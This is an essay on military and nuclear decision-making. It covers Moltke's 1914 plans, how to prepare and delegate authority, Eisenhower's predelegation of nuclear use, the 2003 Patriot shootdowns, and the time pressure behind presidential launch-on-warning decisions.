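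In an essay in Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues' *New Light on 1914?* (2017), Marc Trachtenberg calls the claim that Russian mobilisation cut off a settlement powerful and "largely correct", but he argues that the leaders knew what they were risking. On 24 and 25 July the Russian government decided on secret measures that would let it mobilise faster later. Russia could have taken harmless measures openly, so in Trachtenberg's view the secrecy shows that its leaders understood the danger.

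His other objection is that the military measures helped to start the negotiations that they later cut short. Bethmann had thought the Russians were bluffing, and he pressed Austria to negotiate only after he learned on 29 July that Russia had ordered a partial mobilisation. So there was no separate diplomatic process that would have reached a settlement if the generals had stayed out. Governments mobilised to show that they were serious, and the signal was credible because mobilising was dangerous.

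The memorandum of 29 July is good evidence for Trachtenberg as well as for Taylor. Moltke described each mobilisation as something the next government would be forced to do. But he wrote this to the head of the government three days before Germany mobilised, so Bethmann can't have thought that mobilisation was only a gesture. (Trachtenberg dates the memorandum to 28 July, which would have given him another day.)

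Moltke's "must" also deserves some suspicion, because a planner who wants a certain outcome has a reason to present it as unavoidable. In Levy, Mulligan and colleagues' *Beginning the Great War* (2014), a discussion among historians, John Röhl cites an admiral's diary from December 1912 in which Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, wanted war "the sooner the better". Bethmann later admitted that it had been a preventive war "in a certain sense", which means that the generals' belief that their chance of victory was shrinking had influenced him.

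Historians still disagree about how deliberate German policy was. Röhl argues that Germany's leaders carried out a carefully laid plan to start a war, while Thomas Otte replies that they blundered because they had no plan of action. Dale Copeland, responding to Trachtenberg, thinks that Germany preferred a continental war to a local one and that the order of the mobilisations therefore explains little. If he is right, the German leaders already wanted the war, and the timetable only set its schedule.

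Trachtenberg better explains why governments took the risk, because the documents show people who knew that mobilisation could bring war and went ahead. But they could know this without knowing which war the army had prepared for. The Kaiser probably did not understand that the General Staff had kept up only one plan, since he told Moltke to turn everything east. (The exact words are uncertain because Moltke wrote down the exchange after he lost his post that autumn.) Taylor's argument holds up on this narrower point. The plan turned a quarrel with Russia into an attack on France and Belgium, which made it much harder for Britain to stay out, though it did not force Germany to fight.

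Railways alone don't explain this rigidity. *War Planning* describes the preparations of 1914 as continuous and often murky, with anxious officials reversing themselves at the last minute and sometimes improvising major changes. Russia, for example, used a modified version of its Mobilization Schedule No. 19A. Moltke had more room to change plans in 1913, when he let the eastern plan lapse, than on the evening of 1 August 1914.

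### What to check in a prepared option

A decision-maker needs at least one alternative that people could start carrying out today, in addition to the plan she expects to use. An outdated plan doesn't meet this standard, so she should ask when somebody last updated the alternative and which units know their part in it. Staffs asked for several options can add a few that nobody would choose. She can test for this by having a different officer spend an hour explaining how each alternative would begin.

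The alternative need not be as good as the main plan or cover the whole operation. Germany could have kept a plan for moving four armies east and leaving the others to defend in the west. This would have taken the General Staff a good deal of work every year for a war that Moltke thought unlikely, and he had a fair case for putting the effort elsewhere. But the choice affected what the Kaiser could later decide, so Moltke should have asked him and the Chancellor to make it in 1913, and told them how much work keeping the plan would take.

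She also needs a way to stop. Each option should state who can halt it, how long the order takes to reach the last unit, and which steps nobody can undo. If a halt order takes 20 minutes to arrive, she has to send it at least 20 minutes before the first irreversible step. On the border with Luxembourg, the order to halt came too late for the leading party. Planning places to pause helps, since an army halted halfway along its railway lines may be in more danger than one that has arrived or never left. The brigade's engineers could wait at a fork in the road from which they can still reach either site, and the matrix entry could name the fork.

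An option needs a review date, after which nobody may use it without checking it again. Regular revision is not enough. The German General Staff revised its mobilisation plan every year and kept the train timetables up to date, but in the process it dropped the alternative. A useful review starts with the assumptions. In 1913 the most important one was that France would fight, and a reviewer could have asked what the army would do if France didn't. The reviewer should also list what the planners have dropped since the last review, because a decision-maker who never knew about an option won't notice that it is gone.

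Finally, the person who will give the order needs to have rehearsed it. The Kaiser enjoyed interfering in army manoeuvres, for which he had little talent, and Mombauer writes that Moltke agreed to become chief of the General Staff only if the Kaiser's part in them was limited. The manoeuvres became more useful as a result, but the Kaiser needed to practise the decision to go to war more than he needed to practise leading troops in a mock battle.

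Such a rehearsal can take an hour in an office. The staff gives the decision-maker an invented report that contradicts the plan, such as a telegram promising that France will stay neutral, and asks for her orders. If the staff can't carry them out, everyone learns this while there is still time to write another plan. At least one invented report should fit no entry in the matrix, so that the decision-maker also practises deciding without a prepared option. McDonald and Sprang recommend a similar discussion after every operation, covering who made each decision, whether someone lower down could have made it, whether it could have become a trigger, and what information was missing.

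## Delegating authority to act without asking

Even a well-rehearsed decision-maker may be out of reach when a decision is needed. The order that the brigade commander signed at 5:56 let the battalion commander at the water's edge halt the crossing without her approval if the current ran too fast. If he had to ask first, he might wait ten minutes for an answer on a busy radio while boats drifted downstream.

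The permission saves time, but if it is only one line in an order, the battalion commander may not know how fast is too fast, whether he can stop other battalions as well as his own, or who decides when to start again. A fuller version would settle these points in advance.

| Part of the permission | What the order says |
|---|---|
| Act permitted | Stop all boats and vehicles from entering the river at the northern site |
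| Conditions | The current passes 1.5 metres a second at the engineers' gauge, or two boats in a row miss the landing point |
| Limits | He may not move the crossing, recall troops from the far bank or restart the crossing |
| Reporting duty | Tell brigade headquarters within five minutes and give the reading |
| Expiry | 18:00, or earlier if the last company has crossed |
| Who can withdraw it | The brigade commander or her deputy, by radio; the battalion commander repeats the order back |

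A subordinate repeats back an order withdrawing his permission to act because the withdrawal takes effect only when he hears it. Until then, he will act on the old permission in good faith. The order granting the permission should also say whether someone else inherits it if he is wounded. A missile crew or a software agent with a standing permission needs the same terms.

Headquarters often leave it unclear who has the authority to decide. The U.S. Army's *FY 23 Mission Command Training in Large-Scale Combat Operation, Key Observations* (2024) describes staffs in exercises who were unsure which unit was responsible for striking a target or protecting an important site. It recommends publishing a "delegation of authorities matrix", a table of who may decide what. One headquarters let its deputy commander approve strikes (a right called "target engagement authority") on targets that came up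 during the fight, so that these strikes did not have to wait for the commander.

Rules of engagement, which tell soldiers when they may use force, contain the same parts. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the U.S. Army's Patriot air defence system had permission to fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense, the crews had no assigned role against aircraft. Although the act, the condition and the limit seem clear as written, a computer judged whether the condition was met, and it could mistake an aircraft for a missile.

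### When asking costs more than mistakes

Suppose a subordinate faces 100 incidents in which he might need to act. If he has to ask first, he misses his chance in 60 of them because the answer comes too late. If he can act without asking, he misses none, but he commits five wrong acts that his superior would have prevented. Delegation therefore does less harm than asking only if a wrong act is less than 60/5 = 12 times as harmful as a missed chance.

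The threshold depends on how well each arrangement works.

| Situation | Missed chances that delegation avoids | Wrong acts that asking prevents | Delegate if a wrong act costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 60 | 5 | 12 |
| A direct line brings answers sooner | 20 | 5 | 4 |
| Tighter limits send 20 of the incidents back to the superior | 48 | 2 | 24 |
| The superior approves nearly everything | 60 | 1 | 60 |

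In the third row, 12 of the 20 incidents that go back to the superior still expire, but the limits prevent three of the five wrong acts. In the last row, the superior rubber-stamps requests, so her subordinates wait for an answer that hardly ever changes what they do. She should either learn enough to refuse some requests or stop making people ask.

A single rare disaster can account for most of the average harm from wrong acts. If four of the five wrong acts do 2 units of harm each and the fifth does 100, the average is 21.6, and asking is better. But if a limit rules out the fifth, the other four do only 8 units of harm in total, and delegation is much better. A superior who is unsure whether to delegate should therefore first identify the worst thing the subordinate could do under the permission and try to rule it out.

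She also needs a rough idea of how often requests would expire before she answered them and how often she would refuse them. Her staff can count both in an exercise in which subordinates have to ask. The counts will be rough, because some of her refusals may be mistakes and subordinates may take more care when nobody checks them first. Once she has delegated, she will hear about wrong acts but not about the delays she avoided, so one bad incident can easily make the arrangement look worse than it is.

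### Acting first and reversing later

A superior can also let her subordinate act without approval and overrule him afterwards, which Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation. She may examine his project after he starts it and stop it, but stopping it involves a loss. In their example, the project she would have preferred is worth either a little or a lot to her, and the loss from reversing his choice lies between the two values. She therefore overrules him only when her preferred project is worth a lot. He has more freedom than if he needed approval first, but less than if nobody could overrule him.

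This can change the answer to the earlier calculation. Suppose three of the five wrong acts do harm of 4 each and the other two do harm of 60 each. The total loss from delegating is 132, against 60 from asking, so she should make him ask. If she can reverse any act at a loss of 10, she will leave the three small mistakes alone and reverse the two large ones. The loss from delegating then falls to 12 + 20 = 32, which is less than the loss from asking.

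But she has to find out in time. If she learns of only one of the two large mistakes while she can still reverse it, the total is 12 + 10 + 60 = 82, and asking is better again. The arrangement depends on the subordinate reporting to her, and the subordinate may not want to. Aghion and Tirole show that an agent whose aims differ enough from the principal's will keep information from her if it would help her overrule him. It is safer if someone else reports to her as well, such as the engineers who read the river gauge.

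Contingent delegation fails when nobody can undo the act. A harbour master who closes a port by mistake can reopen it an hour later, but a crew that shoots down the wrong aircraft can't undo the deaths. The two large mistakes then cause a loss of 60 each however quickly the superior hears of them, and the total is 132 again. She can punish the subordinate or withdraw his permission, which may prevent the next mistake but doesn't undo this one. When an act is irreversible, reviewing it afterwards gives her no more control over it than full delegation does.

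Some acts can be undone only for a short time. Patriot operators, for example, have a few seconds in which they can abort a missile in flight. A commander may be able to delegate the reversible part of an act and keep authority over the rest. The brigade's engineers could drive the bridging equipment to the fork in the road on their own authority, provided that only the commander could send it on to the southern site.

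### Nuclear weapons when nobody can reach the president

In the 1950s the U.S. government had to plan for a Soviet attack that killed the president or cut his communications, which would leave commanders unable to ask him for permission to act. President Dwight D. Eisenhower therefore gave some of them advance permission to use nuclear weapons, an irreversible act. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes how he did it, using documents that stayed secret for about forty years.

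Eisenhower first delegated authority to use nuclear weapons in the mid-1950s, for air defence over American territory. In May 1957 he approved broader guidelines, and officials spent more than two years turning them into instructions. These gave authority to the heads of major commands, including the Strategic Air Command and the American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. Eisenhower wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

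The conditions were a list of major attacks, including a nuclear attack on the United States, a missile launched at it from a submarine, and a major assault on an area abroad occupied by large American forces. This wording excluded border incidents and minor clashes. The permission lasted only until the commander could reach the president or someone entitled to act for him.

Eisenhower worked on the wording himself. In June 1958 he objected that giving such authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", though he accepted that a fast response might require more delegation. In November 1959 he asked the deputy secretary of defense, Thomas Gates, to meet the commanders and make sure they all understood the instructions the same way.

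The instructions still left much to the commanders' judgment. Apart from the reference to missiles, they did not distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on American forces abroad. If Soviet and allied tanks had overrun the Americans in West Germany and nobody could reach the president, the commander in Europe could have been the first to use nuclear weapons. Eisenhower had reservations about this, but it matched NATO's plans at the time. He trusted his commanders and did not believe Soviet leaders would choose their own destruction.

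One argument for advance authority is that an enemy gains less by killing the president if others can retaliate. But the authority deters only an enemy who knows or suspects that it exists, and the public first learned of it in the early 1980s. Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, expected the instructions to leak to allied governments, which he feared might then restrict the weapons on their soil or expel American forces.

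President Kennedy kept the instructions, and President Lyndon Johnson approved an updated version in March 1964 under the code name Furtherance. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) quotes notes from a briefing that month, which describe power passing from the president to the vice president and then to the secretary of defense. But the United States had no vice president at the time, and by law the Speaker of the House came next. A commander who reached the Speaker might not have known whether that contact ended his permission to act.

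By 1968 the instructions had a more serious fault. According to the National Security Archive's *Notes of the President's Meeting* (1968), which record a discussion on 14 October, they ordered a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the United States came under attack and the president was dead or missing. The order applied whichever of the two had attacked, even if the attack was conventional, small or accidental.

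Secretary of Defense Clark Clifford recommended that commanders be able to limit their response and direct it at only one country. They would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. They would also receive a second document summarizing nuclear agreements with other countries. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, said of the old instructions, "This was dangerous." The military chiefs agreed, and Johnson approved the changes the next day.

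The new instructions narrowed the conditions for nuclear use but gave commanders more choice about how to respond. The old instructions were dangerous partly because they left so little to judgment. A commander who could see that a single missile had gone off by accident still had orders for a full attack on two countries. Someone authorized to take an irreversible action needs to be free to do less than the authorization allows.

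It is not publicly known whether or when a president withdrew this authority. Johnson's staff passed the papers to Henry Kissinger, the next national security adviser, and the released documents do not show whether President Nixon changed the policy. Later governments made elaborate plans to keep a lawful successor alive and in contact, which would reduce the need for advance authority. In 2012 Burr wrote that the public record did not show whether these plans had replaced advance authority. A president who can be reached decides personally, and may have only minutes to do so.

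### Air defences that fire on preset rules

Some attacks come too fast for anyone to ask permission, even from a commander in the next room. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries with defences that can select and fire on incoming weapons by themselves while a person supervises. The permission is then a rule in a computer, which can act before the supervisor has understood the situation.

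The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes Aegis, which protects American warships, as an automated system that covers every step "from detection to kill" and can track more than 100 targets at once. People still decide in advance much of what such a system will do. The Navy's specification for ship combat-system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, refers to "doctrine" that the crew enters by hand to select and adjust the ship's automatic reactions to threats.

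In an invented example, a captain sets a rule to engage anything that approaches from the north below 30 metres, at more than 900 kilometres an hour, without giving a friendly identification signal. If the radar first detects a missile at that speed 25 kilometres away, the captain has at most 100 seconds to notice a mistake and stop the engagement. He had far more control an hour earlier, when he chose the direction and the height and speed limits, and decided how long the rule would stay on.

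Patriot has two modes. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that in semi-automatic mode the system fires only after an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The mode therefore determines whether the system fires when an operator is confused or ten seconds late.

Hawley, a psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, learned from one of its engineers that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft fly. When the Army introduced Patriot in the 1980s, it told units not to use the automatic mode. But people can't control every step of an engagement with a ballistic missile, so crews used it against Iraqi missiles in 1991, and the mode's apparent success led the Army to trust it.

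### Two shootdowns in 2003

At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The British inquiry's findings appear in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The jet's identification equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about. As the jet descended, the Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery and received no friendly reply from it. The operators had about a minute to decide, and they followed their rules of engagement when they fired.

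A person decided to launch. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, notes that the system was in a mode that required human approval and that the operator accepted its wrong identification. So the crew had the formal authority to fire, but the people who programmed the classification criteria had much of the real authority. They had made the criteria very broad, to cover anti-radiation missiles worldwide. The British board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

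The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their battalion through a neighbouring battery's radio. They had been trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The board found that if they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

After this accident, commanders wanted to check again before any launch, so they put the launchers on standby, but they left the system in automatic mode. In early April, Patriot reported a ballistic missile. According to Hawley, this was a false report caused by radar interference. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires at once. The Patriot missile searched for its target, found a U.S. Navy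 F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

The standby setting was supposed to separate a reversible step from an irreversible one. It failed because the officer did not know, or did not remember, that one order would cause both. The Army's inquiry recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thinks the recommendation was unfair and relied heavily on hindsight.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a different emphasis in the findings of U.S. Central Command, which ran the war. Operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. Agreement between observers helps only if they can make different mistakes. If all three posts were looking at tracks distorted by the same interference, the second and third opinions added very little.

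### Whether the permission was worth it

The Defense Science Board counted nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending, and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. The two wrong shootdowns amount to only about one per 20,000 flights, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, points out that American crews fired at only 11 targets, so 18 per cent of their engagements were against their own side. As with false reports of a rare trigger, the share was high because nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

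The ask-or-delegate calculation can give a rough idea of whether delegation was worthwhile. Suppose that asking a higher headquarters would have prevented both shootdowns but let all nine ballistic missiles through. Delegation was then worthwhile if losing an aircraft was less than 4.5 times as bad as letting a missile through. The nine missiles did no damage and killed nobody, and the Board judged the missile defence a substantial success.

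The permission to fire at anti-radiation missiles looks much worse. All nine correct engagements were against ballistic missiles. American crews used this permission once, against the Tornado, and killed two allied airmen. Commanders could not have known beforehand that it would bring no benefit, but they could have asked how likely Iraq was to use such weapons and allowed automatic or hurried firing only against the threats they expected. This might have saved the Tornado, though not the F/A-18, which was shot down because of a false ballistic missile track.

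The Board found that Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and suited to a heavy missile attack, and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Hawley adds that earlier tests had shown Patriot misclassifying aircraft and missiles, but that the operators' training did not cover this. He puts much of the blame on designers, trainers and commanders for choices they had made years before.

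They agree less about the remedy. The Board wanted operators to have more oversight and control. Hawley also recommended this in 2007, but by 2017 he doubted that people could do the job reliably. An Army general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." In Hawley's view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever the rules require. He still supports automatic firing against a mass attack, which would overwhelm any crew, but wants longer training that includes confusing cases.

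Scharre raises a further objection to automatic firing. A thousand crews are very unlikely to make the same mistake at once, because people make mistakes in different ways, but identical machines can. The wrong acts in the ask-or-delegate calculation might then all happen on the same morning, before anyone has had time to withdraw the permission.

Better software would reduce some of these risks, and better crews might too. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles within about a minute at American fighters over the Red Sea. The first destroyed a jet, whose crew ejected, and the second missed. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* (2025) reports that the ship had identified the first jet as an anti-ship missile. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the investigation found that the captain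 "had low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident to too little training with the rest of the carrier group and a crew that did not challenge the captain forcefully enough.

### Why crises also pull decisions upward

After the F/A-18 was shot down, the U.S. Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, no longer let crews fire without specific approval for each launch, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get approval. By luck, Iraq fired no more missiles at the areas Patriot protected, so the rule did no harm.

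The Air Force's reaction fits what researchers call the centralisation thesis, which holds that crises generally centralise authority. Leaders have good reasons to take control, since one unit's mistake can harm the whole campaign and several units may need to act together. They may also have the worse reason that taking control looks decisive after an accident.

In *Crisis Decision Making: The Centralization Thesis Revisited* (1993), 't Hart, Rosenthal and Kouzmin argued that centralisation is only one of several ways governments respond to crises, and that decisions may also stay with, or pass to, people closer to events. This is a useful correction, but it does not settle whether a commander should centralise or delegate authority in a particular case.

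In a crisis, high stakes push decisions up to senior leaders, but a shortage of time pushes them down to subordinates. Eisenhower's instructions allowed for both pressures by letting commanders make the decision only when they could not reach him. The same crisis can also centralise some decisions and decentralise others, as when a cabinet decides whether to evacuate a city and police officers decide which streets to close.

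| | Favours deciding higher up | Favours delegating |
|---|---|---|
| Time | An answer can arrive before the chance passes | The chance will pass first |
| Knowledge | The superior sees facts that the subordinate can't | The important facts are visible only on the spot |
| Effects | The act affects allies or neighbouring units | The effects stay within one unit's area |
| Reversal | Nobody can undo the act | Somebody can undo it cheaply and in time |
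| Experience | The situation is new | It has come up often enough to test the conditions |

Aghion and Tirole would add that a superior who knows a subject well from experience should usually keep decisions about it, because she needs a subordinate's initiative less. They also describe a compromise in which the superior delegates to someone whose aims lie between hers and the subordinate's. A deputy commander who decides on targets may serve this purpose. The deputy can answer faster than the commander and sees more than the battery does.

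Delegation is hardest when there is no time to ask and no way to undo the act, as with Patriot. A superior can then limit the permission to the threats she most needs to stop. She can also look for an action that does less harm if it is wrong. The battalion commander at the river may stop the crossing on his own authority but must ask before restarting it, because an unnecessary halt might delay the crossing by an hour, while a wrong restart could drown a platoon.

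A superior who takes authority back after an accident should set a date for reconsidering that decision, just as she would set an expiry date when delegating authority. Otherwise an emergency restriction can become permanent. The Air Force still held the authority to approve every Patriot launch when Hawley wrote in 2017, fourteen years after the shootdowns.

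## Gaining time instead of deciding faster

Eisenhower's instructions covered an attack in which nobody could reach the president. Knight-Boyle (2025) reports in *All the King's Weapons* that the last formal permission of this kind appears to have ended in 1992. Today only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, and no adviser has to agree. But if the warning system reports incoming missiles, the president may have less than ten minutes to decide, about a third of the time the brigade commander had to study her river crossing.

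A decision-maker can try to postpone the deadline instead of deciding faster. Nobody can slow the missiles in a nuclear attack, but much of the deadline exists because those missiles would destroy American weapons, and a government can change its own weapons.

### Where the thirty minutes go

A missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that, according to the Congressional Research Service. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. Their data goes to the Pentagon's command centre, to Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces, and to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks.

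Blair (2018) writes in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that warning crews have three minutes from the first reports to say whether North America is under attack. If they think it may be, officers bring increasingly senior people into a conference call and eventually connect the president. About ten minutes after the launch, ground radars can begin to pick up the missiles.

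The head of Strategic Command then briefs the president on the options. After choosing one, the president reads out a code from a card, known as the "biscuit", to prove who is giving the order. The Pentagon can send the order to the launch crews within a minute. Land-based Minuteman crews can fire about two minutes after receiving it, and submarines need about 15 minutes. A 1975 RAND study, published by the National Security Archive (2019), estimated that the Minutemen would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision.

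The timeline below combines these figures for an attack from Russia. The times for confirming the attack and briefing the president are assumptions.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Missiles leave their silos in Russia |
| 1 | Satellites report the launch |
| 4 | Warning crews give their first assessment |
| 4 to 10 | Officers and advisers confer and connect the president |
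| 10 | Ground radars begin to detect the missiles |
| 12 | Crews confirm that the radars and satellites agree |
| 14 | The briefing ends and the president starts to deliberate |
| 22 | Last moment to decide, with a minute to spare |
| 30 | Warheads reach the American silos |

The president gets eight of the 30 minutes. If the missiles come from a submarine 15 minutes away, the president must decide by minute 7, which leaves three minutes after the first assessment for the conference, the briefing and the decision. A 1981 Pentagon report considered a scenario in which attacks on the command system began only 3.5 minutes after the first submarine missile broke the surface. It found that no combination of equipment and procedures was fast enough.

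From minute 22, the president can no longer fire the land-based missiles before the warheads hit them. Submarines at sea could still fire hours or weeks later. Launch on warning means firing after sensors report an attack but before the first warhead lands. Officials often call it "launch under attack".

### How officials write the strike options

Nobody could design a large nuclear strike in eight minutes, so the president has prepared options. Knight-Boyle describes how officials write them. The president first issues guidance on what the weapons should achieve if deterrence fails, or keeps a predecessor's guidance. The Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff turn it into more detailed instructions. Military planners then choose targets and match them with weapons of suitable range, accuracy and explosive power, while lawyers check the plans against the laws of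 war. The Secretary and the Chairman also help approve the options and brief the president on them.

The options go into the "black book", which a military aide carries in a briefcase near the president. President Jimmy Carter complained that the book was too dense for a quick decision, so officials reduced it to a simpler list, which a former aide compared to a breakfast menu. Blair describes a single page that shows the major options graphically. Planners keep the targets up to date, for example by removing missile silos that Russia dismantles.

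Like the brigade's plan to switch to the southern site, these options are approved for use on order. The president has full formal authority over whether to use an option, but the planners and the people who wrote the guidance have much of the real authority over what the option contains. When Knight-Boyle's report came out in September 2025, Donald Trump was president, but the latest guidance was President Biden's from 2024.

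The president can ask for a strike that isn't on the list. Planners can put together a new option with a few weapons fairly quickly, but lawyers still have to review it, and Blair estimates a new option could take hours or days. In the eight-minute case, the president can realistically only choose from the list or wait.

### Whether the president really decides

Bruce Blair, who was a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, argued that the procedure pushes the president towards launching, which he called "jamming" the president. Crews and commanders work through checklists and expect an order to follow. The briefing may last only 30 seconds, after which officers may press the president to decide within six minutes. Some advisers may not be on the line, because notifications in exercises and real incidents often failed to reach them in time.

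General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, made the same criticism. Official policy was to absorb the first wave of an attack and then respond, but Butler said commanders never accepted this in practice and built a system that "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch".

In 2018 Congress asked for a study of the president's decision time, and the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a federally funded research centre, carried it out. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) argue that a president can always decline to launch, ask for more information or choose another response. They describe officials going back and forth between assessing the attack and considering options, with no presumption that the process ends in a launch. They also consider the eight-minute case the least likely.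 They think a president is more likely to face the decision after an enemy has used a nuclear weapon in a regional war, with hours or days to respond.

Chambers and colleagues think the ability to launch quickly also helps deter an attack. If Russia's leaders were confident of destroying the American missiles in their silos, they might expect the United States to give in afterwards. They can't be confident of that if the missiles might be launched before the Russian warheads arrive.

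Both sides agree that the president has formal authority but disagree about real authority. Neither has evidence that settles the dispute. The IDA team interviewed 33 experts and ran two table-top exercises, but acknowledges that many of its conclusions are subjective. Blair relied partly on his own experience and on private conversations, which other researchers can't easily check.

One detail in the IDA study supports Blair. Officials had recently made the conference scripts more conversational and "less interrogative", and training less focused on a massive attack. They would have had little reason to do this if the old scripts had put no pressure on anyone. But the changes may also have made Blair's description partly out of date. A better test would put former senior officials through the same exercise, with a real attack in some runs and a false alarm in others, and count how often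 they chose to wait.

### What officials said in secret

Some American officials had criticised launch on warning long before, in documents that the National Security Archive has collected. In 1970 Paul Nitze, a member of the American arms control delegation, said it would be "inexcusably dangerous" during an intense crisis. But he thought the United States might have to adopt the policy if its missile silos became vulnerable.

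A 1978 Pentagon study found that the ability to launch under attack might strengthen deterrence but was not a good way to keep the missile force effective. Launching under attack would require the president and every potential successor to understand the warning systems thoroughly. If the president lost contact, authority would also have to pass quickly to a properly briefed successor. The study concluded that a president could decide to retaliate in a few minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so."

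The following year William Odom, a lieutenant colonel on the White House national security staff, recommended removing the option from the war plan, but his advice had no effect. He thought the warning systems were not good enough to show that the missile silos were under attack. He also objected that the plan aimed at Soviet silos that would already be empty, and that its explosions could destroy American warheads arriving in a second strike.

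Better sensors have weakened Odom's first objection, and planners could answer the other two by changing the targets and the timing. The main objection in the 1978 study is harder to answer because it concerns how much a person can absorb in a few minutes.

President Ronald Reagan's nuclear directive tried to keep the deterrent benefit of launch on warning without committing him to launch. Under it, the United States would not rely on this option in an "irrevocable manner", but Soviet planners should remain uncertain about what the United States would do. This makes sense because the option deters only before an attack. If missiles appear to be on their way, either deterrence has failed or the warning is false. A president may benefit from having the option and still have good reason not to use it.

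### When the warning is false

Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, told Blair about a telephone call in the middle of the night reporting 220 Soviet missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was preparing to call Carter when a third call cancelled the alarm. He recalled worrying most about how to convince a groggy president that the attack was real and needed an immediate response.

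Blair dates this alarm to 1979 and attributes it to a faulty computer chip, but Chambers and colleagues place the chip failure in 1980. The 1979 alarm came from a test scenario of a Soviet attack that someone had loaded into the warning system. Whichever alarm it was, Brzezinski's account suggests that an adviser who believes a warning can put pressure on a president even without a script.

A more recent mistake shows how slow a correction can be. At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's Emergency Management Agency pushed the wrong button, and phones, televisions and radios across the state warned of an incoming ballistic missile. The agency corrected the alert by email 18 minutes later and by text message 38 minutes later. A missile with a 15-minute flight would have landed before the email, and one with a 30-minute flight before the text message.

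The military had detected no missile, so this alarm did not lead to a launch decision. Knight-Boyle asks what people would have believed if the alarm had come during a conflict with a nuclear-armed enemy, when they might have suspected a cyberattack on the warning system.

Chambers and colleagues point out that officials recognised every past false alarm before a president had to make a launch decision. Two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles also have to confirm an attack, which is a safeguard because a satellite fault is unlikely to produce the same mistake in a radar. But a few successes under mostly peaceful conditions don't show how the system would perform in a war. Blair adds that missile tests have become more common, and that officers have notified presidents several times about launches whose purpose was unclear.

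### Four ways to relieve the pressure

The IDA study considers four ways to relieve time pressure: getting more warning, making better use of the available time, reducing the need to act quickly, and giving up the option of a prompt launch. It recommends measures of the first three kinds and rejects the fourth.

Chambers and colleagues recommend gaining more warning by looking for signs that an enemy is preparing to use nuclear weapons, such as unusual movements of its forces or intercepted orders. American watch teams monitored Soviet forces for such signs every day during the Cold War, but governments have since given this work less attention. Chambers and colleagues also recommend faster ways to find out what has happened after a nuclear explosion. They expect much less from better missile sensors, because the warning can't be longer than the missile's flight time. In the timeline above,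 instant detection would give the president nine minutes instead of eight.

Blair objects that starting earlier means starting with weaker evidence. He writes that Strategic Command sometimes begins the procedure before a missile has left the ground. Chambers and colleagues accept that officials could misread early signs, but think the harm would be limited if those signs led only to planning. This seems right as long as the president's advisers know they are in a planning meeting and nobody asks for a launch decision.

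The cheapest improvement the study found was to make better use of the time available. Most of the advisers who would join the conference have had little contact with nuclear procedures. The study recommends regular exercises and a handbook that sets out, for each nuclear-armed adversary, the decisions that might arise and the information they would require. It also recommends more reliable communications and a display that lets the president understand the situation faster.

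These changes would help, but Blair considers a six-minute deadline "ridiculous" however well people prepare for it. Practice could also make a president quicker at choosing a strike without making it easier to wait. Some exercises should therefore end as false alarms, and the staff should practise what it would do if the president declined to choose.

The third approach is to reduce the need to act quickly. Suppose that starting a nuclear war by mistake would be 100 times as bad as losing the silo-based missiles unused. Launching on warning then makes sense only if the president is more than 99 per cent sure the attack is real. If the country had enough other weapons that losing those missiles would be only a tenth as bad as before, the president would have to be 99.9 per cent sure. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear policy official on the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that confidence in a warning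 can be very high but is almost never absolute.

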